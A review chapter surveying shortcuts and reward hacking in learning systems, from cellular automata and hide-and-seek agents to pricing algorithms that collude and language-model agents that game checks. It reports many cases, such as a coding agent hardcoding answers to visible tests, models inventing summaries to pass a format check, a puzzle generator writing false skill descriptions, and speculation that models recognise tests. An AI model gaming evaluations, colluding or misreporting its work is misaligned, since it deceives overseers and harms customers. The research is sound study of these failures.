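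Sixteen numbers describe each cell. Four give its colour and opacity, and the other twelve have no set meaning, so cells can use them as signals. At each step, a network of about 8,000 parameters calculates how to change a cell's numbers, based on their current values and how they vary across the surrounding three-by-three block. Each cell skips about half of its updates at random, so the picture cannot depend on all the cells updating in sync.

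In the first experiment, the researchers started from a single live cell, ran the rule for 64 to 96 steps, and compared the grid with a target picture pixel by pixel. Gradient descent adjusted the rule to reduce the difference. The trained rules grew the pictures, but when the researchers ran them longer, some patterns died out and others never stopped growing. A few happened to be almost stable.

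The training error covered only a short window, so it did not penalise anything that happened afterwards. Suppose a cell has to go from a brightness of 0 to a brightness of 1 in ten steps. One rule adds 0.1 at every step, and another halves the remaining distance to 1 at every step. After ten steps, the adding rule gives exactly 1 and the halving rule gives 0.999, so the adding rule has a slightly lower error. After 20 steps, the adding rule gives 2, while the halving rule is still close to 1. Varying the number of steps the cell runs in training rules out drift this fast, but not drift that begins after the longest training run.

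The researchers fixed this by training the rule on its own earlier results. They kept a pool of 1,024 grids, each starting as a single live cell. At each training step they drew 32 grids, replaced the one farthest from the target with a fresh seed, ran the rule on all of them, and put the results back in the pool. A grid that goes through this ten times has run for 640 to 960 steps. In the example, the adding rule would now start from 1, end at 2 and receive a large error.

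This training pushes the rule to return to the picture from the incomplete and incorrect states it produced earlier, which makes the picture an attractor. The fresh seeds preserve the rule's ability to grow the picture from scratch.

Some patterns also repaired damage, although nobody had trained them to. Quanta Magazine reports that this was Mordvintsev's first sign that he was onto something. The ability varied between patterns, so the researchers began erasing random circles from some of the grids in the pool. The resulting rules repaired damage much more reliably, including rectangular holes, which had never appeared in training.

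Researchers had often inferred that a neural cellular automaton has an attractor because its image still looked right after many steps. Kvalsund and Stovold (2026), in *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, examined the dynamics of one that grows an image of a gecko. They found that it oscillates instead of settling into a fixed state, and that a large disturbance can push it into a second mode separate from the original attractor. Making the target an attractor therefore doesn't guarantee that it is the only one.

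Nearby organisms are another source of disturbance. *Identity Increases Stability in Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) trains each organism alone and places it near others only in testing. In one version, every living cell must also reproduce an identity number from the seed cell. The paper finds that this identity makes the organisms more stable.

### Losing a goal by dividing it up

Agents that work well alone can also fail when they meet. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a formal account of why. Let F\* be a test of what the designer wants from the whole system. The designer can seldom train for F\* directly, because each agent has only local information and it is hard to work backwards from a joint result to the right individual actions. So each agent i gets its own test F̂ᵢ, and the system counts as correct if it passes

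F̂ = F̂₁ ∧ F̂₂ ∧ … ∧ F̂_N,

where ∧ means "and". Altmann and colleagues use "emergence" in a narrow sense for behaviour that passes F̂ but fails F\*. The gap can appear even if F\* is perfect, because the individual tests may leave out how the agents affect one another. Training adds another approximation, since a learned policy usually passes its own test only most of the time.

They demonstrated this in two small grid worlds where two agents collect targets. An agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 50 for each target. They prepared each agent independently and then ran the pair together, as a factory might combine robots from different vendors. Some agents used reinforcement learning, and others planned a route with a standard algorithm.

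In one world, coins lie along a quarter circle, and one agent starts equally far from the coins at either end. If it heads for the end nearer the other agent, the other agent gets there first. Both then go for the next coin, and the other agent again arrives first. In an example with five coins, one agent collected all of them in 20 steps while the other followed and got none. Both types of agent showed unwanted behaviour in 15 of 20 random arrangements of coins.

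In the other world, each agent must pass through a single doorway to reach a target in the opposite room. The agents start equally far from the doorway, so they arrive together and block each other until the run ends after 30 steps. Each agent takes the shortest route, which would work if it were alone.

The researchers fixed the coin problem for the learning agents by adding distance to any target whose path crossed the other agent. The agents then split the five coins between them. Across the random arrangements, the fixes for the two types of agent saved at least four steps on average. The researchers fixed the doorway problem by sending one learning agent on a short detour whenever the distances were equal. Both agents then reached their targets in 13 steps on average, but training had converged in only six of ten runs.

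The researchers built these ties deliberately, so the results don't show how often such ties occur elsewhere. The formal model shows where the individual tests differ from the global aim, but the designer still has to run the agents together to find out what behaviour results. The fixes also depended on the researchers knowing exactly what had gone wrong.

### Hide-and-seek

Agents that train together can adapt to one another, so a fixed list of ties and fixes no longer covers what they might do. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. At each step, hiders earn 1 point if they are all out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. Seekers get the opposite score. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns points, which gives the hiders time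 to prepare. The agents can grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but get no reward for doing so.

Early versions of the hide-and-seek game had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues describe hiders grabbing a wall and running backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and say that the hiders would always win this way. Packt Hub, repeating OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, describes hiders running endlessly with a box "in rare cases", so it is unclear how common the strategy was. OpenAI's researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside it.

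At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to push boxes together or against walls and lock them to form shelters. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to move ramps to the shelters and jump in. Within another 10 million games, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before they built anything.

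The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and "surf" to the shelter. The simulator let agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they were off the ground, so a seeker could stand on a box, hold it and carry it along. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter.

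The agents found other flaws in the physics. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Packt Hub also lists seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp and launched themselves upward. OpenAI wrote in its account of the project that agents "quite often" find unintended ways to exploit an environment.

Building a shelter and pushing a ramp through a wall both keep the hiders out of sight, so both earn the same reward. The researchers welcomed the shelters because people might build them too. Competition may encourage agents to look for flaws, since the seekers started surfing on boxes only after the hiders had blocked their easier way in. Competition also helped correct this exploit, because hiders could stop the surfing by locking the boxes. But when the hiders ran away forever, the seekers had no effective response, and the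 researchers had to change the environment.

Varied training conditions also mattered. With random walls and rooms, the agents reached all six stages, from running and chasing to locking every box. Without walls, they reached four. With no walls and only one agent per team, they reached two, and the hiders just ran away using boxes as movable shields.

In a related game, seekers collected food and hiders tried to protect it. The researchers designed the game hoping that the hiders would build large, elaborate forts around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and trap them there with boxes, which protected the food very well.

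Reward is a poor measure of whether such agents are improving, because one team's gain is the other's loss. Baker and colleagues therefore retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks. On three of them, the agents learned faster and did better than two comparison groups, though the differences were small. On a task that required building a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly than agents with no previous training and ended up with the same reward, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too entangled with one another to reuse easily.

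### An adversary that favoured one side

A competing learner can also set the tasks. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted to generate training mazes automatically. If a learner called the adversary gets a reward whenever the agent in training fails, it can just build mazes with no route to the goal. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent. The agent they want to train is the *protagonist*, the added one is the *antagonist*, and the adversary's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's *regret*:

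regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score.

An impossible maze gives both agents 0, so the adversary earns nothing. If the antagonist scores 0.8 and the protagonist 0.2, the adversary earns the difference, 0.6. This gives it a reason to build mazes that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't yet. As the protagonist improves, the adversary has to make the mazes harder to keep earning reward.

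This worked better than the alternatives in mazes. On a hand-designed labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials. Agents trained against an adversary rewarded only for making them fail succeeded in 10%, and those trained on random layouts never succeeded. On another hand-designed maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups never did.

Dharna and colleagues report that an attempt to use PAIRED in robotics failed. The adversary could apply forces to a simulated robot by changing a joint's resistance while the robot moved. It appeared to apply noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and to make the task easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap between their scores and so increased the adversary's reward.

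It is not known how the adversary told the two agents apart. The agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current state revealed which of them was controlling it. The antagonist may also have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognise. Dharna and colleagues present both ideas as possibilities, but they call the behaviour collusion in their heading and treat the recognition as established in their closing discussion. The evidence for unequal treatment is stronger than the evidence for any particular mechanism.

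The difference in scores estimates regret only if both agents face the same conditions, so unequal treatment by any mechanism makes the estimate invalid. Suppose two equally capable agents would each score 100 if left alone. An adversary that holds the protagonist down to 20 and leaves the antagonist alone earns a reward of 80, although the protagonist has nothing to learn from the antagonist.

The published robotics experiment used a simulated hopping robot. The adversary observed only the time step, and both agents received the same forces, so the adversary could not favour either agent. Agents trained this way coped better with changes in the robot's mass and friction than agents trained against an adversary that simply minimised their score.

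Cooperation between the antagonist and adversary is useful as long as the adversary cannot give the protagonist and antagonist different tasks. The main theoretical guarantee of Dennis and colleagues assumes that the antagonist and adversary coordinate their choices, and in the maze experiments, versions that disrupted this cooperation did worse.

### A code without concepts

Agents that share a reward can develop a private code. In a game introduced by Lazaridou and colleagues in 2017, a Sender is given two pictures of different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, with one marked as the target. It sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary to a Receiver, which is given the pictures in random order and must pick the target. Both earn a point if the Receiver is right. The designers hoped the symbols would come to stand for concepts, as words do.

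A Sender that has to tell a Receiver which of two pictures is the target, for example a beaver or a bayonet, could use one symbol for "the target is the brighter picture" and another for "the target is the darker picture". This code works for almost any two pictures, and neither agent has to recognise what they show. To discourage such codes, Lazaridou and colleagues introduced a version in which the Receiver sees a different beaver and a different bayonet from the Sender.

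In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated both versions and then tested the agents on random noise, which contains no objects. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

| Training | Tested on the same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents see the same pictures | 100 | 72 | 95 |
| Agents see different pictures | 98 | 83 | 87 |

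Agents from both versions communicated very well about noise. Those trained on different pictures did slightly better on noise than on their training task. When the researchers swapped which of two noise patterns was the target, the Sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. This suggests that the symbols described how one input compared with the other, not what either input was.

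Bouchacourt and Baroni also looked at which pictures the agents treated as similar. After successful training on the same pictures, the Sender's and Receiver's similarity judgements correlated at 0.98 with each other, but at only 0.33 with similarities in the original input. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 for the Sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input but 0.94 for the Sender.

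A code that works without concepts could still make some use of them when they are available, so the noise test does not prove that the agents ignored them. In the version with different pictures, the Sender's representations of items in the same broad class, such as furniture, became somewhat more similar. But representations of pictures of the same specific thing became less similar in both versions, which is hard to explain if the symbols stood for things. The code seems to rely on low-level properties of the images, though Bouchacourt and Baroni could not identify which.

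Another limitation is that the agents received their pictures through a fixed, pretrained vision network. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out that such studies show how a code relates to the agents' input, but not how communication might shape their perception. The version with different pictures was also hard to learn, and only 19 of 100 runs succeeded.

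### Prices above the competitive level

Each seller in a market may have a clear objective, but nobody sets one for the market as a whole. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to and they couldn't communicate. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices high by responding to one another without an explicit agreement.

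The algorithms used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how profitable each price is likely to be in the long run. After charging price p in situation s, which might be the prices in the previous round, the algorithm updates its estimate:

new Q(s, p) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, p) + α × [profit + δ × best Q in the next situation].

Here α sets how fast the estimate changes, and δ, the discount factor, sets how much future profit counts. The formula does not include the rival's profit.

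A small calculation shows how high prices can be stable anyway. Suppose two firms sell a product that costs 4 to make, and 100 customers will each pay up to 10 for it. Competition pushes the price down to about 4. If both firms charge 10 and split the customers, each earns 50 × 6 = 300 per round. A firm that charges slightly less gets every customer and earns almost 600, but only once if its rival responds by selling at cost from then on. Keeping the price high is worth

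300 + 300δ + 300δ² + … = 300 / (1 − δ),

which is at least 600 if δ is 0.5 or more. Patient firms therefore have no reason to undercut each other, even without an agreement.

Algorithms in a simulation may keep prices high because they have learned such threats, or because they stopped experimenting before discovering that undercutting is profitable. To find out which, a researcher can force one algorithm to cut its price and watch how the other responds. Calvano and colleagues found that the rival retaliated for a while and that prices then gradually returned to their high level, which looks more like collusion than a failure to learn.

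Researchers dispute how far this applies to real markets. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of how to govern collusion between AI agents, notes that the stability of collusion depends on the timing of firms' moves and on what they can observe. Q-learning also often needs long training, and competitors may be able to exploit it. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues stress these practical barriers and argue that language models deserve separate study because they can follow instructions in ordinary language and work in many environments.

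Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents based on language models also reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small differences in the wording of the agents' instructions could change the prices considerably. This makes the problem harder to inspect than a flawed reward, because a firm might ask only for high long-term profit and choose its wording for unrelated reasons.

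Learners can also collude by dividing up a market. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 study in which firms run by language models decided how much of several products to supply. Firms with a memory of earlier rounds came to specialise in different products, even though they could not communicate directly. The only supplier of a product can keep its price high without matching anyone else's. The same paper cites Affonso (2026), in which shopping platforms and sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of language models that shop for consumers.

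These outcomes give firms the profit they wanted. They are shortcuts only by the standards of customers and competition authorities, which nobody trained the algorithms to meet. In the terms of Altmann and colleagues, the market can fail the public's test even when every firm passes its own.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies of this kind have used identical or nearly identical agents in simple markets. It examines whether collusion survives when the agents differ, using a theoretical model and agents based on the language model DeepSeek-R1. Patience is one difference that matters in theory. In the example above, if one firm has a δ of only 0.4, it values keeping the price high at 300/0.6 = 500, so it would rather undercut and take 600. The equal split then fails, however patient the other firm is.

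More competitors also make collusion harder in this simple model. With n firms, each gets only 1/n of the customers at the high price, so δ must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for five firms. Real markets have both kinds of variety, and sellers may also use different models, which *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines. The simulations show that independent learners can arrive at high prices, but results from a few near-identical sellers are a poor guide to how often this happens in a varied market.

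## Does a language model's knowledge of human intent prevent shortcuts?

Learning systems have found shortcuts even when researchers put human knowledge into the reward, the learner's starting behaviour or the judge that scores its work. The program that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners had no information about what a race is for. A language model learns from human writing and can explain that the point of a race is to finish it, so it might do what its designers meant even when the reward they wrote has a loophole.

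### Finding the Oracle in NetHack

NetHack is a 1987 computer game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used the language model Llama 2 to reward an agent for making progress in it. The game prints short messages, such as "The door opens." Llama 2 compared pairs of messages and chose the more promising one, and a smaller network learned to turn these choices into a score r for any message. The agent's reward for a message was

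r / N³,

where N counts how often the message had appeared in the current game. A second appearance was therefore worth an eighth of the first. Messages with scores in the lower half earned nothing. Without the discount for repetition, the agent got stuck in loops, because Llama 2 favoured picking up and using equipment and the agent had no action for doing so.

An agent trained only on a reward based on Llama 2's preferences scored higher in the game than an agent trained on the score itself. It also behaved more as people would expect. Players start with a pet that helps them, but killing it earns points. The agent trained on the score killed its pet 99.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for the other agent, though the second figure varied widely between runs.

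The researchers then gave the agent the harder task of finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. They added Llama 2's reward to a reward for standing next to the Oracle. The agent was scored as successful about 30% of the time (Dharna and colleagues put it at 40%), while no earlier method had made real progress without human demonstrations. But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, which it killed and ate. Eating the mould causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle. This counted as success because the checking program identified the Oracle by appearance.

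Llama 2 judged messages from the game but did not check whether the agent had succeeded, so its knowledge of human intent could not prevent the exploit. The reward based on its judgements made the agent better at surviving, which the agent needed to reach the exploit. An agent trained only on the reward for finding the Oracle never discovered the exploit. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because the two rewards produced the unwanted behaviour only in combination.

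The agent could also learn the intended solution. When the researchers reworded Llama 2's instructions without changing their meaning much, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. When they stopped counting successes that occurred while the agent was hallucinating, an agent trained with the original instructions still solved the task, though less often.

### Crafting without crafting

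A system can also gain knowledge of human behaviour through imitation. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes a network that learned to play Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building things, from about 70,000 hours of online video. The videos did not record which keys the players pressed, so a second network inferred the key presses after training on a small set of recordings that included them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the first network for each item it obtained on the way to a diamond pickaxe, a tool that takes most skilled players over 20 minutes to make.

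Dharna and colleagues report that this reward had a loophole. A glitch could make an item appear in the player's inventory without using any materials. The item was useless, but the reward program counted it. An agent that started from general imitation learned to use the glitch to collect the reward for a crafting table, which left it without a working table for making tools. A version with extra training on videos of the start of new games did not learn to do this.

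The rewards may explain this. A crafting table earned 1 point whether it was real or not. With a real table, the agent could also earn 1 point each for a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe, a furnace and a full load of cobblestone. If the agent gets all four half the time, a real table is worth 3 points on average. If it gets them one time in a hundred, a real table is worth 1.04, barely more than a fake one, which requires no wood. The extra videos made the network craft more often from the start, so it was more likely to discover the additional rewards from a real table.

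| Starting point | Final reward (approximate) | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | Almost none | A few sticks |
| Imitation of all the videos | 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Extra imitation of early play | 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

It is less clear how much harm the loophole did. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers thought it was the main reason the agent with general imitation failed to learn even the first steps towards a pickaxe. But in the published results, that agent mined iron ore and made furnaces, which it could not have done without real tools. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* attributes the agent's failure at the next step, smelting iron, to how rarely the original network would have done it. The fake tables may have mainly affected other training runs.

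### False descriptions of programming puzzles

Language models can also run an open-ended search. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system that invents programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle that should require a given combination of skills, such as recursion and geometry. Another makes 50 attempts to solve it, and a labeller identifies which of 20 skills the puzzle actually requires. As in MAP-Elites, an archive stores the puzzles by type, in this case by which of 21,700 possible combinations of skills they require.

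In early experiments, the generator often wrote a simple, generic puzzle with a description that listed the requested skills, whether or not the puzzle needed them. The labeller based its labels on the description, so the puzzle went into the archive under a rare combination of skills. The system then chose it unusually often as an example for later puzzles, and the misleading descriptions spread. Dharna and colleagues report that most of the archive filled up, which made the puzzles look far more varied than they were.

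This process does not require an intention to deceive, although it has been described as lying. The generator received a request for certain skills and produced text that matched it. The archive then kept and copied whatever the labeller accepted.

Pourcel and colleagues responded by hiding the generator's claims. A model that did not know which skills had been requested now described each puzzle, and the labeller no longer saw the generator's comments. They say that this "mitigates" the problem, but warn that any signal based on a model's judgement can be exploited in similar ways.

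Pourcel and colleagues trusted their measure of difficulty more, because it came from running code. A puzzle counted as valid if the solver succeeded at least once in 50 attempts, and as harder the less often the solver succeeded. A puzzle that accepted each answer with a 1 in 50 chance, whatever the answer was, would pass as valid about 64% of the time and look extremely hard. They thought of this exploit but never saw it in their experiments.

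A judge can also fail when everything is described accurately. Dharna and colleagues describe Rainbow Teaming, a project that searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe responses, to help developers find its weaknesses. A classifier scored how likely each response was to be unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier labelled harmless responses as unsafe, and the archive of prompts filled with attacks that did not work. The team had better results with a judge that compared responses instead of scoring them.

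### When the intent is still changing

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly, building on the versions that score well. The user supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, a starting program and an evaluation function that scores each version. The models can therefore read what the user wants as they search.

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The work led to several published papers, but reward hacking was common. One user recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Some programs interfered with how their own scores were calculated.

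Before each run, a critique agent checked the experiment for ways of cheating that AlphaEvolve's developers had seen before. Bäuerle and colleagues found that it effectively identified common loopholes, but users still encountered others after the search started. This evidence comes from interviews and messages rather than a count of loopholes caught and missed. It still suggests that a language model can use knowledge of past failures to protect an evaluation, but that this knowledge does not cover every loophole a long search can find.

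The mathematicians also had to work out what they wanted. In one problem, the aim was to cut every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible. The number of hyperplanes alone gave the search too little guidance, so a user asked about partial scores for solutions that came close. The user warned against the obvious choice of rewarding solutions that cut most of the edges, because cutting 99% of them is a very different problem from cutting them all. The team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge. Like the targets in CoastRunners, a partial score helps guide the search but might lead it away from the intended goal.

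Bäuerle and colleagues call this process "intentmaking", and it limits how well knowledge of intent can prevent shortcuts. A model may understand the problem statement perfectly, but the statement may leave out a condition the mathematician has not yet thought of.

### How often do language models game a task?

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something their users would not want. In one, a model has to complete several written tasks, but one task file is empty. A program checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and made up a summary of an article it had never seen. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In two coding settings, one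 test expects a wrong output, so a correct program cannot pass every test.

In some settings, the gaming rate is a difference in behaviour. For example, a customer-service model has to give every customer a link for rating its performance. If it leaves out the link for 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its gaming rate is 20 percentage points.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested leading models, mostly from 2025, and all of them gamed the task at least some of the time in a majority of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. In one setting, however, the model learns that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer, which it could reasonably take as a hint about what the user wants. The researchers accept that some settings may be ambiguous, but point out that in most of them at least one model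 rarely gamed the task.

They also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The gaming rate rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that gamed 10% of tasks before training would game 13% to 27% afterwards. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The models had been trained on mathematics and code, which may explain the difference.

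Part of the increase may come from greater ability, because before reinforcement learning some models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models trained with reinforcement learning. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models compared gamed the tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error.

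A further experiment tested whether the models had misunderstood what people wanted by explicitly telling each one not to use the exploit. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting, so unclear instructions may have caused much of it there. In the coding settings it fell only a little. Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gaming well, since the instruction had ruled out that exact behaviour. Outside the laboratory, a designer would seldom know which exploit to forbid.

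### Long coding tasks

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured shortcuts in larger pieces of work. Their 30 programming tasks range from a simple file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. An agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, which check each feature separately. Hidden tests check whether the same features work together, as the specification requires. The measure is

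gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and several other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Nearly all of them passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6's average gap between visible and hidden test results was about 43 to 48 percentage points, whichever of three search methods controlled its attempts.

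In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. It produced 2,900 lines of code that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected for scores on the visible tests, so it discarded the genuine compiler.

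Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program could join two tables, group rows and filter groups, but it used separate code for each operation and could not pass information between them. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", although they say that failures like this one are not deliberate. "Shortcut" fits better, since the program satisfied the selecting signal without having the structure the designers wanted.

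Some of the gap may also reflect a lack of ability. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents could do the work when the visible tests covered it. But on the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points.

For every tenfold increase in program size, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points, but size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

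More capable models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, while reinforcement learning for reasoning increased gaming in the study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In SpecBench, a program written without shortcuts can pass all the visible tests, so a model that programs better has less need of a shortcut. In the other study's coding settings, a correct program always fails one test, so even a better programmer cannot pass every test without gaming. Greater ability therefore reduces shortcuts most when the intended solution can score as high as the shortcut.

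### Have newer models improved?

Reports on newer models show that they cheat less often on some tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for tasks that a model cannot complete honestly. The table shows how often each model cheated, with and without an instruction not to.

| Task | Model | No instruction | Instruction against cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
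| Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Impossible tasks on a computer screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Claude Mythos Preview, the newer model, cheated less than Claude Opus 4.6 in every comparison and responded better to the instruction not to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more often on the screen tasks when told not to. Claude Mythos Preview still cheated on a fifth of the coding problems after an explicit instruction not to.

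OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a much larger improvement. In a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result from one test is strong evidence that developers can reduce a known kind of gaming, but weaker evidence that they can reduce unfamiliar kinds. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

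The blog post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that a model could pass many of these tests while only appearing to be aligned, and suggests that it might recognise when it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues very rarely saw models mention that they might be in a test. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the rate of such remarks is only a lower limit on how often models recognise tests.

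### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Knowledge of human intent should help most with constraints that every expert takes for granted. Dharna and colleagues describe a neural network that learned to control the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. It kept the plasma stable with coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the researchers never to do it again. The network had no information about mechanical strain, and the reward did not account for it. A language model that reviewed the plan might well have spotted the omission, much as AlphaEvolve's critique agent spots familiar loopholes.

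However, language models do not always recognise shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark of 517 recorded attempts at coding tasks, covering 54 categories of reward hacking, in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks.

Training can also direct a model's knowledge towards the shortcut. A team at OpenAI trained a language model too hard against a second model that scored how positive a text was. The language model learned to steer the story to a wedding party, whatever the prompt. Most of the transitions made sense, so the model was using what it knew about stories to reach the ending that scored best. In one case it ended the story and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The model that answered 0 to every science question had collapsed in a similar way, but onto a meaningless answer.

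*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that "character training" before reinforcement learning did not prevent models from learning to exploit flawed tests in coding tasks. The character training gave some models assigned rules and others a set of values.

Rewarding only the final result gives a model little reason to prefer the intended method. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach correct answers to science questions by guessing and checking instead of deriving them. It conjectures that reinforcement learning encourages this, because a model that says it cannot solve a problem receives no reward, while one whose guesses succeed one time in ten receives 0.1 on average, and a lucky guess receives the same reward as a correct derivation. A controlled training experiment is still needed to test this conjecture.

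A model's behaviour before reinforcement learning is also a poor guide to how it will behave later. *SimHack* (2026) records the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploit the reward. Some models that cheated more often at the start took much longer to reach this point than models that had cheated less. For the same starting model, the timing also varied with the order of the training problems, the number of attempts per problem and the size of the updates. Developers therefore cannot rely on a low initial rate of cheating and need to keep measuring it during training.

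## Which design choices reduce shortcuts, and by how much?

Since a learner can take a shortcut even when it has information about what people want, most remedies change the training data, the reward, the judge or the amount of optimisation. Designers also need ways to notice the shortcuts that remain. The choice of remedy depends on whether a shortcut scores the same as the intended solution or higher, because a remedy for one case can be useless or even harmful in the other.

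### Breaking the coincidence

When a shortcut works as well as the intended solution in training, it is usually because two things coincide there, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin in testing, and larger shares reduced it further. The researchers also recorded how often agents died or got stuck, which let them distinguish a change of goal from a change in skill.

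Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level also collected coins elsewhere in the level. A maze required more variation. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a region near the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why including a small share of levels where the shortcut fails may not be enough to prevent it. If the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the shortcut fails in only 1% of levels, an agent that always takes the shortcut loses at most 0.01 on average compared with the best policy. Training seldom finds the best policy, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best average reward, the agent may still be taking the shortcut.

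One experiment used a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels that separated the intended goal from the shortcut.

| Intended goal | Shortcut | Share needed with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the corner where it usually is | About 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to the dish it usually lies on | About 1% |
| Open chests with keys | Collect as many keys as possible | About 10% |

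A designer can make better use of rare levels by choosing levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the agent's reward. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so those levels come up more often in training. In the corner maze, every regret-based method tested worked when only 1% of the underlying levels separated the goals. The strongest method, which also edited levels and calculated regret exactly, worked in all three mazes even when that share was 0.001%.

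Designers can seldom calculate regret exactly. A more practical estimate treats the highest reward the agent has earned in a level as the best possible. This worked badly with keys and chests, because agents rarely earned a high reward by chance in the levels that mattered, so the estimated regret there was low. With this estimate, the method that edited levels did worse than random sampling. All these methods also need a correct reward in the rare levels and some way to produce those levels.

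### Retraining on counterexamples

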